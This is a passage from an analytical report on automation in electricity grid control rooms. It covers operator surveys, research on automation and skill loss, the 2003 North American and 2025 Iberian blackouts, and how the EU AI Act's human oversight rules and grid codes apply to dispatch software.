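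Zero is not a sensible target for the skip rate either. NESO's simplified analysis of limited data put the lowest achievable rate at 21% or more, partly because units cannot change their output instantly. If that is right, at most about a third of the skips in December 2025 were avoidable. In January 2026 NESO proposed a temporary target of 30% and warned that a lower rate does not guarantee a lower cost. For example, an operator trying to meet the target could use up a battery at 4 p.m. and then need a more expensive source at 6 p.m.

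To learn how well operators do when they deviate from advice, NESO would have to record both the advice and the action taken. It plans to log key decisions and the reasons for them. With a record of both advice and action, an analyst could find the cases where they differed and compare what happened with a simulation in which the operator followed the advice.

### What Nordic operators say

Svensson's research is about attitudes to automation, and it has no count of overrides either. Svensson interviewed 18 people who worked in or around the control rooms of Nordic grid companies, hydroelectric plants and nuclear plants. Nine of them had worked as operators. She then sent a questionnaire to control room staff at the Nordic transmission system operators and received 15 replies. She gives the answers as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

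| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated tools will become more common | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| They will make my tasks more efficient | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| I am optimistic about their introduction | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| My current tools improve my job performance | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| I am satisfied with my current tools | 4 | 2 | 9 |

Most of these operators wanted more automation but disliked the tools they had. They complained of bugs that took too long to fix, tools put into use without full testing, and alarm lists that gave many events the same priority. One wrote that users have little say in the final product. Another reported double-checking everything and wished operators could calculate once and trust the process.

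One grid operator expected automation to leave operators less involved on ordinary days and feared having to step in without support during a failure. Another asked about manual procedures, "will we forget how to do it without automation?" A third doubted that operators would want the new skills on offer, which were fixing bugs and learning how algorithms work.

The sample is small and far from random. A contact person at each company passed the questionnaire on, some contacts never replied, and the companies do not disclose how many operators they employ, so the response rate is unknown. Even if the sample had been random, 9 optimists out of 15 would be compatible with a true share between about a third and five sixths. At least one person answered before automated balancing began in March 2025, so the replies are partly about what operators expected from it.

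Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) have since published the questionnaire study as a journal article, *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*. It rests on the same number of replies, so it should not count as a second piece of evidence. They link the operators' hesitation to past experience with outdated systems and too many tools. That explanation is plausible, and it suggests that a company that wants its staff to trust a new program should start by repairing the ones they already use.

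### Bainbridge and the loss of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had also raised the operator's concern about forgetting the manual procedures, in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that designers who automate a plant because they consider people unreliable still leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators must then monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

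Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. Bainbridge distinguished the physical skill of controlling a process from the knowledge needed to diagnose it. People retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they develop it only by trying something and seeing the result. An operator who has watched a screen for five years may have lost much of both. The work is also harder because operators take over when something unusual is happening.

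An operator who takes over must also know the current state of the process. Bainbridge described plant operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been monitoring lacks the picture of the process that comes from controlling it, and must build one during the emergency.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Vigilance research has shown that even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a source where little happens for much more than half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. A good automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. If a company installed a program because it makes better or faster decisions than people, the operator cannot easily check those decisions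 as they happen.

Bainbridge also pointed out that early results can mislead. The first people to supervise an automatic system used to do the work by hand, and the system depends on skills that their successors will never acquire. Operators in the Nordic control rooms selected manual reserves by telephone until March 2025, so they know what a sensible selection looks like. By 2040, most operators may never have made one, so a smooth first year proves little about how the control room would cope with a failure then.

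She proposed that operators practise on simulators and, where possible, take manual control for a short period in every shift. Manual practice would be awkward on a shared grid, where one company's session changes the flows in its neighbours' lines. Simulators avoid that problem, but they can't be programmed with faults that nobody has imagined. She concluded that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. A company that buys a program to save on staff is unlikely to plan for that training.

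Her paper supports its argument with examples from industry and the psychology of its time. It identifies mechanisms but doesn't measure how fast skills fade in a control room. Later studies of pilots and doctors suggest that the rate varies with the skill.

### Experiments on automation and failure

Experiments have tested part of her argument. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it takes over more of a task or a later stage of it, such as selecting an action instead of analysing information.

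As the degree of automation rose, people and machines together performed better while the automation worked, and the people's workload tended to fall. When the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and were less aware of the situation. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the bigger they are, the harder they fall."

The losses were most likely to appear once a machine went beyond analysing information and began selecting actions. Software that specifies how much a British operator should take from each zone is past that point, even though a person still sends the instruction. GridOptions is near it, since it offers several plans and leaves the operator to choose.

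The result does not settle whether a company should automate, because that depends on how often failures occur. Suppose that a program saves £100 an hour in normal operation, but that the staff's weaker response adds £1 million to the damage each time it fails. The company breaks even if the program fails once in 10,000 hours, or about every 14 months. If it fails every ten years, automation is well worth the money. (The figures are invented, and a company can rarely know the second one in advance.)

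Jamieson and Skraaning want researchers to move beyond artificial test situations. For *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested trained nuclear operators in a realistic simulator. Contrary to the predicted trade-off, operators who had worked with more automation did not cope measurably worse when conditions became difficult.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same journal, in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). They objected to the type of automation in the experiment, to the way Jamieson and Skraaning had assessed awareness, and to the lack of a measure of routine performance. The experiment might also have had too few participants to detect a real effect. They added that the operators' own ratings did show signs of the predicted pattern. Three of them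 had helped to establish the finding they were defending, but their objections are serious, because a study that finds no difference is persuasive only if it would probably have found one that existed.

For grids, the meta-analysis better indicates the direction of the risk, while the simulator study is a reason for caution about its size. Trained operators have procedures, colleagues and years of experience, which may well protect them for a while. But an experiment lasting hours or days can show only how people respond to a design, not what happens to their skill over ten years, which was Bainbridge's main concern. A system operator could gather that evidence by running the same failure drill every year and recording how long its staff take to recover, with and without the program.

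### RAND's simulations and the meaning of "operator"

All these studies concern one control room at a time. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), the working paper behind RAND's simulations, models companies that generate power and companies, called load aggregators, that take it on behalf of consumers. Neither kind runs the grid, but RAND presents the simulations to general readers as a study of "grid operators", and they seem to show what happens when some control rooms have AI and others do not. A distribution system operator appears only as the part of the algorithm that decides whose turn it is, and the model has no control room staff who could overrule anything.

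The players take turns choosing how much power to produce or consume. Each earns more by serving its own interests, but all of them lose if production and consumption do not match. A player usually picks the most profitable action and occasionally picks a worse one, according to this formula:

probability of an action = exp(T × its payoff) ÷ the sum of exp(T × payoff) over all available actions

The number T sets how strongly a player prefers good actions. With two actions, worth 2 and 0, a player with T = 1 picks the worse one about 12% of the time, and a player with T = 3 picks it about 0.25% of the time.

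The researchers tested four advantages that AI might give a player: a wider choice of actions, more frequent turns, fewer lost connections and a stronger preference for the best action. They raised the number of players with AI in steps, from one generator and one aggregator to twelve of each, and ran every combination 50 times.

Only the wider choice of actions caused problems. Players with AI could choose any level of output or consumption, while the others could move only a little from their current level. Total welfare rose towards its maximum when few players had AI, but when many did, more and more runs fell to a much worse outcome and stayed there.

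Suppose, for example, that a generator with AI is producing 100 megawatts and, by an unlucky draw, jumps to 400. A generator without AI can change its output by only 10 megawatts per turn, so it needs 30 turns to offset the jump, and other players may make large errors in the meantime. If the first generator had also been limited to 10-megawatt steps, its error would have been small and easy to correct.

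According to RAND's popular account, players without AI struggled to understand the unexpected moves of players with it. In the working paper, the players without AI are mostly a stabilising influence, because their small steps limit the damage from their own errors. Tapia and colleagues got the same bad outcome when they ran the original version of the model, in which every player has the full range of actions. The range of possible moves therefore seems to matter more than the gap between players with and without AI.

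The paper is weak evidence about any particular grid. It has not been formally peer reviewed, its authors could not fully reproduce the results of the model they started from, and the model cannot represent an overloaded line failing and bringing down others. It does offer modest support for limiting how far any one program can move in a single step, which engineers already do. But in the simulations, when every player could take only small steps, welfare settled well above the bad outcome but below the best one.

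### North America, 14 August 2003

Blackout investigations show what operators do under real pressure, but they cover only cases where something went wrong. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) traced the start to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid.

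| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 p.m. | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working, and nobody in the control room notices |
| 3:05 to 3:41 p.m. | Three major lines touch overgrown trees and disconnect, although none is carrying more than its limit |
| About 3:46 p.m. | FirstEnergy and its neighbours begin to realise how serious the situation is |
| 4:06 p.m. | A relay disconnects another major line, and the failure spreads beyond Ohio |
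| By about 4:13 p.m. | The cascade is largely over |

The control room operators had most of two hours to act, but for much of that time they did not know that anything was wrong. Neighbouring companies telephoned about lines that seemed to have failed, but the operators saw no alarms and did not put the reports together. Bainbridge had asked who notices when an alarm system breaks. In this case, FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that servers had failed and restarted them, but they did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again.

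One human intervention in an automatic process made matters worse. The Midwest Independent System Operator, which was responsible for monitoring reliability in the region, had a program that estimated the state of the grid every five minutes. An analyst switched off the automatic runs to fix a data problem, fixed it, and forgot to switch them back on.

The task force concluded that by about 3:46 p.m., only disconnecting at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and even that may have been too late. The blackout eventually cut off 61,800 megawatts, about forty times as much. FirstEnergy had no automatic system to disconnect demand in the area when voltage fell, and its operators did not try to do so manually.

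Of the four conditions for an effective option, these operators most clearly lacked knowledge, so more formal freedom would have done little for them. The task force blamed FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own grid, its lack of awareness on the day, its failure to trim trees and weak support from the organisations that oversaw reliability. It did not find that a program had locked the operators out.

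Two additional kinds of automation would probably have helped. An independent check on the alarm software could have alerted the operators that their screens were out of date, and relays that shed load at low voltage could have acted without anyone understanding the whole situation. But another kind of automation spread the failure. The relay that disconnected the line at 4:06 p.m. responded to the high current and low voltage of an overload as if there were a short circuit.

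The operators did need freedom from blame. Someone who disconnects part of Cleveland at 3:30 p.m. and prevents a blackout will face thousands of angry customers and be unable to prove that a blackout would have happened. The task force recommended shielding operators from liability and retaliation if they shed load under approved guidelines. This protection could not have replaced the missing alarms, but it would make a well-informed operator more willing to act early.

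### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025 left operators far less time. The immediate cause was excessive voltage, which led plants to disconnect one after another. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, set out the sequence in *Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025).

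Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between lines and equipment without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines raise it by producing reactive power.

In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage on the grid oscillated twice. Control room operators responded by reducing exports to France, connecting more lines and changing how a cable link to France operated. They had options and used them competently to calm the oscillations, but these measures also left lines more lightly loaded, which pushed the voltage up and made it harder to control.

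The voltage began to rise quickly at about 12:32. At 12:32:57 a transformer in the province of Granada disconnected, which also disconnected several plants. More plants in the south and west disconnected within seconds, and the voltage rose further with the loss of each one that had been absorbing reactive power. The Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the transformer disconnected.

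In Spain, control room operators handled part of the voltage control by manually switching shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. Manual switching works when voltage drifts over several minutes, but in 27 seconds an operator could hardly have read the alarms, let alone decided which reactor to connect and checked the effect.

Most wind and solar plants had automatic control, but it kept their reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. For example, suppose a solar plant absorbs 20 units of reactive power at an output of 100 megawatts. If a drop in the market price cuts its output to 50 megawatts, it absorbs only 10 units, and the voltage rises. A plant with automatic voltage control would measure the voltage and absorb more reactive power as the voltage rose, whatever its output.

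Conventional plants were supposed to adjust their reactive power in response to voltage, but a committee appointed by the Spanish government reported in June 2025 that some had absorbed less than required. The committee also criticised the planning. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish system operator, had scheduled ten such plants to help control voltage that day, but did not replace one that became unavailable the evening before. Red Eléctrica put more of the blame on the plants, saying they had not met their obligations and some had disconnected when they should not have.

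Giving operators more freedom during the last minute and a half would have been useless. Automatic voltage control at wind and solar plants and reactors that switch themselves would very probably have helped. People could have made a difference earlier by scheduling another plant the evening before or by connecting reactors before the voltage began to climb. Red Eléctrica already had the power to do either, but it would have needed a better warning of how little margin was left.

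Automatic load shedding in Spain and Portugal operated as programmed, but its designers had prepared it for a shortage of power, and this failure began with too much voltage. The relays respond to falling frequency, and by then the frequency was falling because plants had already disconnected. Shedding load also reduces the power that lines carry, which tends to raise the voltage further.

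## Human oversight under the EU AI Act

A legal right to override a program would not have given the operators in Ohio the knowledge they lacked or those in Spain more time. Such a right is nonetheless central to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act allows AI systems that it classes as high-risk but places different duties on their providers and deployers. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. On a grid, the provider is usually a software supplier and the deployer a system operator.

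### Five powers for the person who oversees the system

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and to deliver it in a form that enables those people to do five things. The table's left column condenses the consolidated text of July 2026, from the European Commission's *Article 14*. The other columns apply the four conditions of an effective option: permission, technical access, time and knowledge.

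| What the overseer must be able to do | What this secures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Knowledge of the program | Knowledge of the grid at that moment; time |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, called automation bias | A warning | Time and working conditions that let people act on the warning |
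| Interpret the output correctly | Knowledge of what a recommendation means | Time to check whether it is right |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Technical access | Time; knowledge of a better remedy; the employer's permission |
| Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state | Technical access | Time; the employer's permission |

The duty to help operators understand a system is useful when the system is a learned policy. For example, a supplier could tell operators that its switching program becomes unreliable when the wind differs from the forecast by more than 10%, though operators would still have to notice when that happens.

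Automation bias is harder to address through design. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for putting the burden mainly on providers rather than deployers, which they think does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be difficult to enforce. An operator who receives a recommendation every 72 seconds may be aware of the bias but have no time to resist it, and the employer sets that pace.

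The power to override applies "in any particular situation", so limits that managers set in advance are not enough. The company in the invented dam example met the two conditions for meaningful human control and then removed every button from the control room, so its program would probably fail Article 14 if it were high-risk. But a supplier could satisfy the article with a reject button and a stop button, because the article does not require a list of alternatives like the one in GridOptions or a way to edit a plan.

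Stopping a grid program safely is not simple either, because a grid has to stay in balance, whereas a train is usually safe when it stands still. If demand is rising by 20 megawatts a minute when an operator halts a dispatch program, and the plants stay at their last output, the grid will be 200 megawatts short after ten minutes. To reach a safe state, the program has to hand over to something such as a simpler controller or enough staff to dispatch by hand.

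None of the five powers includes a time requirement. A court could read one into the word "effectively", or into the rule that oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. But providers could argue against that reading because they need to enable the powers only "as appropriate and proportionate". According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), determining when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough, is an open problem.

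Article 14 requires human approval before action in only one case. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must each confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. EU legislators wrote no similar rule for programs that disconnect customers.

### What the system operator has to do

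Under Article 26, a system operator that deploys an AI system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This gives those people the permission to intervene that Article 14 leaves open, and some of the knowledge they need. The article sets no minimum time for them to judge an action, and it lets the company organise its own staff. The company could give the authority to a head of dispatch who works office hours, though it would then have trouble showing that anyone oversees the program at night.

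The company must also monitor the system. If the system appears to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, the company must suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities. The company must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the logs contain both the program's advice and the operator's action, they could provide evidence about deviation from that advice, which Britain's skip rate does not.

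Before introducing a high-risk system at work, employers must inform the workers who will be subject to it, and their representatives, but do not have to ask for consent. It is debatable whether a control room operator is "subject to" a dispatch program or merely uses it.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but softened a duty that applies to all AI systems, including those that are not high-risk. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support it, without guaranteeing any particular level. For an ordinary forecasting tool, this is the Act's main remaining requirement concerning operators' knowledge.

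### Whether the program is an AI system at all

The Act's human oversight rules apply only to AI systems. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

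The Act therefore does not cover frequency relays or, very probably, basic feedback controllers, but it does cover learned switching policies. Whether it covers optimisers is harder to determine.

The argument for leaving optimisation programs out of the Act's definition of AI is that people wrote the objective, the constraints and the method of calculation. In its February 2025 guidelines on the definition, the Commission also excludes systems that rely on well-established optimisation methods, though it accepts that some of them infer. The argument for including them is that the program derives the plan from its inputs, and recital 12 counts approaches based on logic and encoded knowledge as AI. Nor does a program need to have learned from data, since the amended Article 10 still contains a rule for high-risk AI systems whose developers trained no model. An ordinary program that selects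 reserves by price probably falls outside the definition, but a supplier that adds a learned component to it should not assume that it still does.

The EU AI Act does not cover the most strictly preprogrammed controls, even when a relay cuts off power to a whole town. This is defensible if the aim is to regulate unpredictable software, but it does not protect people's ability to deviate from what was programmed.

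### Safety components in electricity supply

An AI system used on a grid is high-risk mainly if its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The electricity entry covers AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating the supply. Recital 55, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, states that such systems are high-risk because their failure could endanger life and health on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic life.

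Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure may endanger them. The Omnibus adds that a system does not qualify if it is used only for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

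Before the amendment, an article for energy executives on Mondaq interpreted "safety component" broadly, so that the possibility of physical damage to infrastructure was enough. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, are much narrower. A safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and assessors should consider whether a backup would prevent the harm. The company using the component must also be formally identified as critical by its government under a separate EU directive.

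That last condition matters for flexible assets, which were Niet and colleagues' main concern. The directive covers companies that aggregate household batteries and chargers, but a government has to name each one. The same program could therefore be high-risk at a national system operator and unregulated at a small charging platform.

The Commission's examples for electricity include these:

| AI program | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
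|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drone control that protect a site | Yes | They directly protect the infrastructure |
| Detection of anomalies, to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | The decisions concern critical functions |
| Demand forecasting to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Warnings of an impending outage | No | The program does not act, and is one precaution among several |
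| Forecasts of imbalance, for instance for every 15 minutes | No | There is no direct link to harm, although errors can affect stability |

It is hard to see why detecting anomalies to support decisions about grid stability is high-risk but warning of an outage is not. The Commission reasons that a wrong warning does not cause an outage. That is true of false alarms, but in the Ohio control room the problem was that alarms failed to appear.

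The examples are also inconsistent about whether a safety component can be something the infrastructure works without. The Commission excludes a program that analyses traffic flow partly because traffic systems "can function without it", but includes a program that detects heavy objects on weak bridges, which it describes as an additional component not needed to manage the bridges. Recital 55 supports the second approach, because it describes safety components as systems that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. A program therefore fits that description less well the more a control room depends on it.

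### The exemptions in Article 6(3)

A provider whose system is on the Annex III list can still claim that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The system must do one of four modest jobs:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews its findings;
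- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

Systems that profile individuals can never use the exemption. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the adopted text of the Omnibus, requires a provider that uses the exemption to record its reasoning before selling the system and to register the system in an EU database. National authorities can request the assessment.

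A program that sorts last month's alarms for an engineer might be exempt from the high-risk class. One that recommends a remedy for an overloaded line could hardly be exempt, because the recommendation is meant to influence what the operator does next. The European Commission is clear that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class simply by requiring human approval. In principle, a program that asks for approval before acting belongs to the same class as one that acts without it, if they have the same purpose. The examples for electricity seem to conflict with this, since several exclude a program because a control room operator makes the final decision.

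### Would a dispatch optimiser fall outside?

The Commission's electricity examples do not include a program that itself sends instructions to power plants or switches lines. Three hypothetical programs show where the boundary might lie.

Program A uses a conventional optimisation method to select reserves every 15 minutes for the greatest economic benefit. The Act's human oversight requirements very likely do not apply to it, because it probably does not meet the definition of AI. Even if it did, its supplier could describe it as performance optimisation and point to the automatic reserves that would cover a failure.

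Program B is a learned policy that opens and closes switches to relieve overloaded lines. It is AI, and it protects equipment from damage by acting directly. The nearest example in the draft is a program that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights, which the Commission counts as high-risk. Program B is probably high-risk too, if the company using it is a critical entity.

Program C is also a learned policy, but it sets the output of power plants to minimise cost while keeping every line within its limit. Its supplier will describe it as an optimiser. But a wrong instruction for 600 megawatts could overload several lines at once and, in a bad case, black out a region where people depend on medical equipment at home. If so, its failure would endanger health and safety, and the exception in the Omnibus applies.

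On the text of the Act, Program C should count as a safety component unless independent protection would reliably catch its errors. The supplier could argue that relays and reserves would normally stop the damage, and that the Commission's draft guidelines exclude imbalance forecasts even though errors in them can affect stability. But Program C takes action itself rather than producing a forecast that people can ignore. The Commission also wrote the draft before legislators adopted the Omnibus, and its guidelines cannot override the Act, which only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret definitively. The supplier's case is still good enough that a system operator that wants the five powers should put them in the contract.

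### The 2021 verdict and the final text

Niet and colleagues criticised the Commission's April 2021 proposal for setting no limit on automation. They credited it with requiring that intervention be possible, banning AI that subliminally distorts people's behaviour in ways likely to cause harm, and helping users understand the system.

| | Proposal of April 2021 | Act as amended in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
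| What counts as AI | A list of techniques that included "search and optimization methods" | Systems that infer how to generate outputs; rules written solely by people are excluded |
| Understanding | Overseers "fully understand" capacities and limits | Overseers "properly understand" the relevant ones |
| Stopping | A stop button or similar procedure | The same, with a halt in a safe state |
| Competence and authority of overseers | In a recital only | A duty of the deployer |
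| Safety component | Performs a safety function, or its failure is dangerous | The same two routes, with a carve-out for optimisation and automation and an exception to it |
| Limit on automating grid operation | None | None |

The legislators improved the oversight rules, which Niet and colleagues had already approved of in the proposal. A person who oversees a high-risk grid program will have clearer authority and a safer way to stop it than under the proposal. The power to override such a program comes close to the ability to deviate that Niet and colleagues asked for.

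The gap they named is still open, because no provision restricts which grid decisions a company may hand to a machine. The range of programs that trigger the oversight duties has probably shrunk. Under the proposal's definition, a conventional dispatch optimiser would at least have counted as AI. The Omnibus also lists automation among the functions that do not by themselves make a system a safety component, which is nearly the opposite of treating automation as a risk in its own right.

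One could defend this as a deliberate choice. Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and automated dispatch that maintains the power supply may do so better than a person with more discretion. Niet and colleagues would then need an argument for limiting automation that does not depend on safety alone, and their short passage on autonomy does not contain one.

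### Duties that begin in December 2027

The oversight duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. System operators therefore have no duties under Articles 14 and 26 yet. The European Union says it delayed the duties mainly because technical standards and the national authorities that are supposed to supervise compliance were not ready on time.

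The standards matter because the Act is general. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply. The Commission included human oversight in its request in 2023, but the Omnibus still describes the standards as delayed. Until a standard exists, a provider has to decide whether a two-minute veto period is effective oversight. A general standard may not settle this question for grids. Leyli-abadi and colleagues conclude that existing frameworks for trustworthy AI, including the Act, need further specialisation for critical systems. The Commission's guidelines on classification are also recent, and Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* reports that consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026.

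Many programs may never have to comply. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, notes that high-risk systems in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a type and model rather than each copy, so a supplier that sells one copy of a dispatch program in November 2027 can still sell the same design in 2029. It is unclear whether retraining a policy on new data changes its design, or whether a state-owned system operator counts as a public authority. Both questions could matter for years because grid companies keep software for a long time.

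### The objection that oversight rules legitimise bad systems

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) is the best-known criticism of such rules. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that most people cannot perform the oversight required of them. The policies then do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, and when it fails, the agency and the supplier can blame that person.

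Applied to a grid, the objection would be that Article 14 helps to sell programs that nobody can supervise. A supplier could add a veto button and an explanation of automation bias, and the system operator could name a competent overseer. Both would then have documents showing compliance after an accident, even if the overseer had only two minutes for a diagnosis that takes four. The overseer would become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had too little time to prevent.

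The Act combines human oversight with other requirements. Providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks and meet standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that persist despite those measures. Without the oversight duty, suppliers could still sell these systems, but with no stop button, and an operator who had good reason to suspect a problem could do nothing about it.

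On a stricter reading of the article, a high-risk system that nobody can oversee effectively is unlawful, because the provider must ensure that people can oversee it effectively. The oversight duty would then indirectly limit automation. But this reading would also prohibit a learned protection system that has to act within milliseconds, however well it worked. Regulators are likely to avoid that result by relying on the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate", which could also excuse the two-minute veto.

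Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then review and approve the case. Grid companies could produce such evidence more easily than most of the agencies he had in mind, because they can test their staff on simulators. A company might insert 40 faulty recommendations into a month of drills and count how many its operators stop in time. If they miss 30, the override is not enough protection, and the company needs an independent check, a cap on what the program can do in one step, or a narrower list of actions it may take without approval.

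## Rules that limit or require automation, and the case for a limit on grids

The AI Act lets system operators automate any grid decision, but operators must also follow grid codes, the technical rules for everyone connected to a grid. These codes apply to relays and optimisers as well as to AI, and they require companies to automate a few actions.

### Grid codes that require automation

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), the EU's grid code for emergencies, requires every transmission system operator to have a plan that includes automatic load shedding. Grid companies must install relays that disconnect customers in steps between a first and a last mandatory frequency. The total demand disconnected must rise roughly in a straight line as the frequency falls between those two points. For example, if a scheme must disconnect 5% of demand at 49 hertz and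 45% at 48, the target at 48.5 hertz is halfway between them, at 25%. If the permitted error is 7 percentage points, the scheme may disconnect between 18% and 32% at that frequency.

Article 15 also requires companies to avoid any intentional delay beyond the time that the relays and switches need to operate. This rules out a veto period, so a company could not program its relays to wait ten seconds for an objection from the control room, however competent the person on shift was. The regulation therefore puts this one action at level 7 or above on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine acts without first giving anyone time to object.

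The same article covers some flexible assets, such as batteries. If a storage unit is charging when the frequency falls, it must automatically start feeding power into the grid, or disconnect if it cannot switch in time, before the relays disconnect customers. Another scheme must automatically reduce production when the frequency is too high. The regulation leaves more to the companies on voltage. Each company decides, based on an assessment of its own grid, whether to use relays that disconnect customers at low voltage, which FirstEnergy lacked in Ohio in 2003.

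Article 47 of the European Commission's regulation also requires grid companies to test their frequency relays at intervals set in each country. The United Kingdom kept these rules, with small amendments, after it left the EU.

In North America, the standards come from NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. The fifth version of its standard PRC-006, *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, requires planning coordinators, the organisations that plan the grid in each area, to design a load-shedding programme. In simulations, the programme must handle a shortage of up to 25% of demand, as when an area uses 10,000 megawatts while its plants produce 7,500. The frequency, normally 60 hertz in North America, must stay within set limits for a minute or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 hertz. The companies that own the equipment then "shall provide automatic tripping of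 Load" as the programme specifies.

If the programme requires it, owners of transmission lines must also switch equipment such as reactors automatically, because voltage can rise too high after relays disconnect customers. The same risk existed in Spain in 2025.

People shape the programme before the relays act and review it afterwards. Under PRC-006, a planning coordinator must answer written comments from the companies concerned before it settles the programme, and must reassess the design at least every five years. If part of the grid splits off and its frequency falls far enough to trigger the relays, the coordinator has a year to assess how they performed. Neither code requires anyone in the control room to approve a disconnection. A general ban on machines that act without approval would therefore conflict with existing law and remove a protection that works only because it needs no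 approval.

### Rules that give authority to people

For slower decisions, the European regulation gives transmission system operators wide powers. When the frequency leaves its permitted range or a line is overloaded, an operator may order certain plants and large users to hold a given level of output, and they must do so without undue delay. The operator may also disconnect them and, if that is not enough, manually disconnect other customers.

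One provision requires a company to adjust its automatic frequency controller so that it does not interfere with these manual instructions. Suppose a control room operator tells a plant to produce 200 megawatts more to support a neighbouring country. The controller, which is designed to keep its own area in balance, detects a surplus of 200 megawatts and lowers other plants' output by the same amount. The instruction then has no effect, even though the operator was free to give it. The provision is the closest that European grid law comes to a right to deviate, but it applies only to serious frequency deviations, and the right belongs to the company.

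The reporting duties, however, slightly favor automatic disconnection. When a company disconnects customers manually, it has 30 days to report its reasons to the regulator. The articles on automatic load shedding do not require a report each time the relays act. The difference is reasonable because planners chose the relay settings in advance, while nobody has yet reviewed a decision that an operator made under pressure. But an operator who expects an inquiry may prefer to wait for the relays to act.

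NERC's rules cover the individual in more detail. Its PER-003 standard requires companies to staff their real-time desks with people with a valid NERC certificate, and the EU's guideline on system operation has a similar requirement. Another NERC standard, TOP-001, requires the company to act to keep its area reliable, either by itself or by instructing others. NERC's glossary defines such an instruction as a command by operating personnel. TOP-001 also lets control room operators approve or refuse planned maintenance of their monitoring and control equipment, so an operator could refuse to let engineers take the alarm system offline on a very hot afternoon.

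These rules ensure that a competent person is present but reserve almost no decisions for that person. A company could put a certified operator at every desk and let a program carry out most of the company's "own actions" while the operator watches. The company could fulfil its duty to act this way, and the operator would have little to decide.

### Regulators' questions and advice about AI

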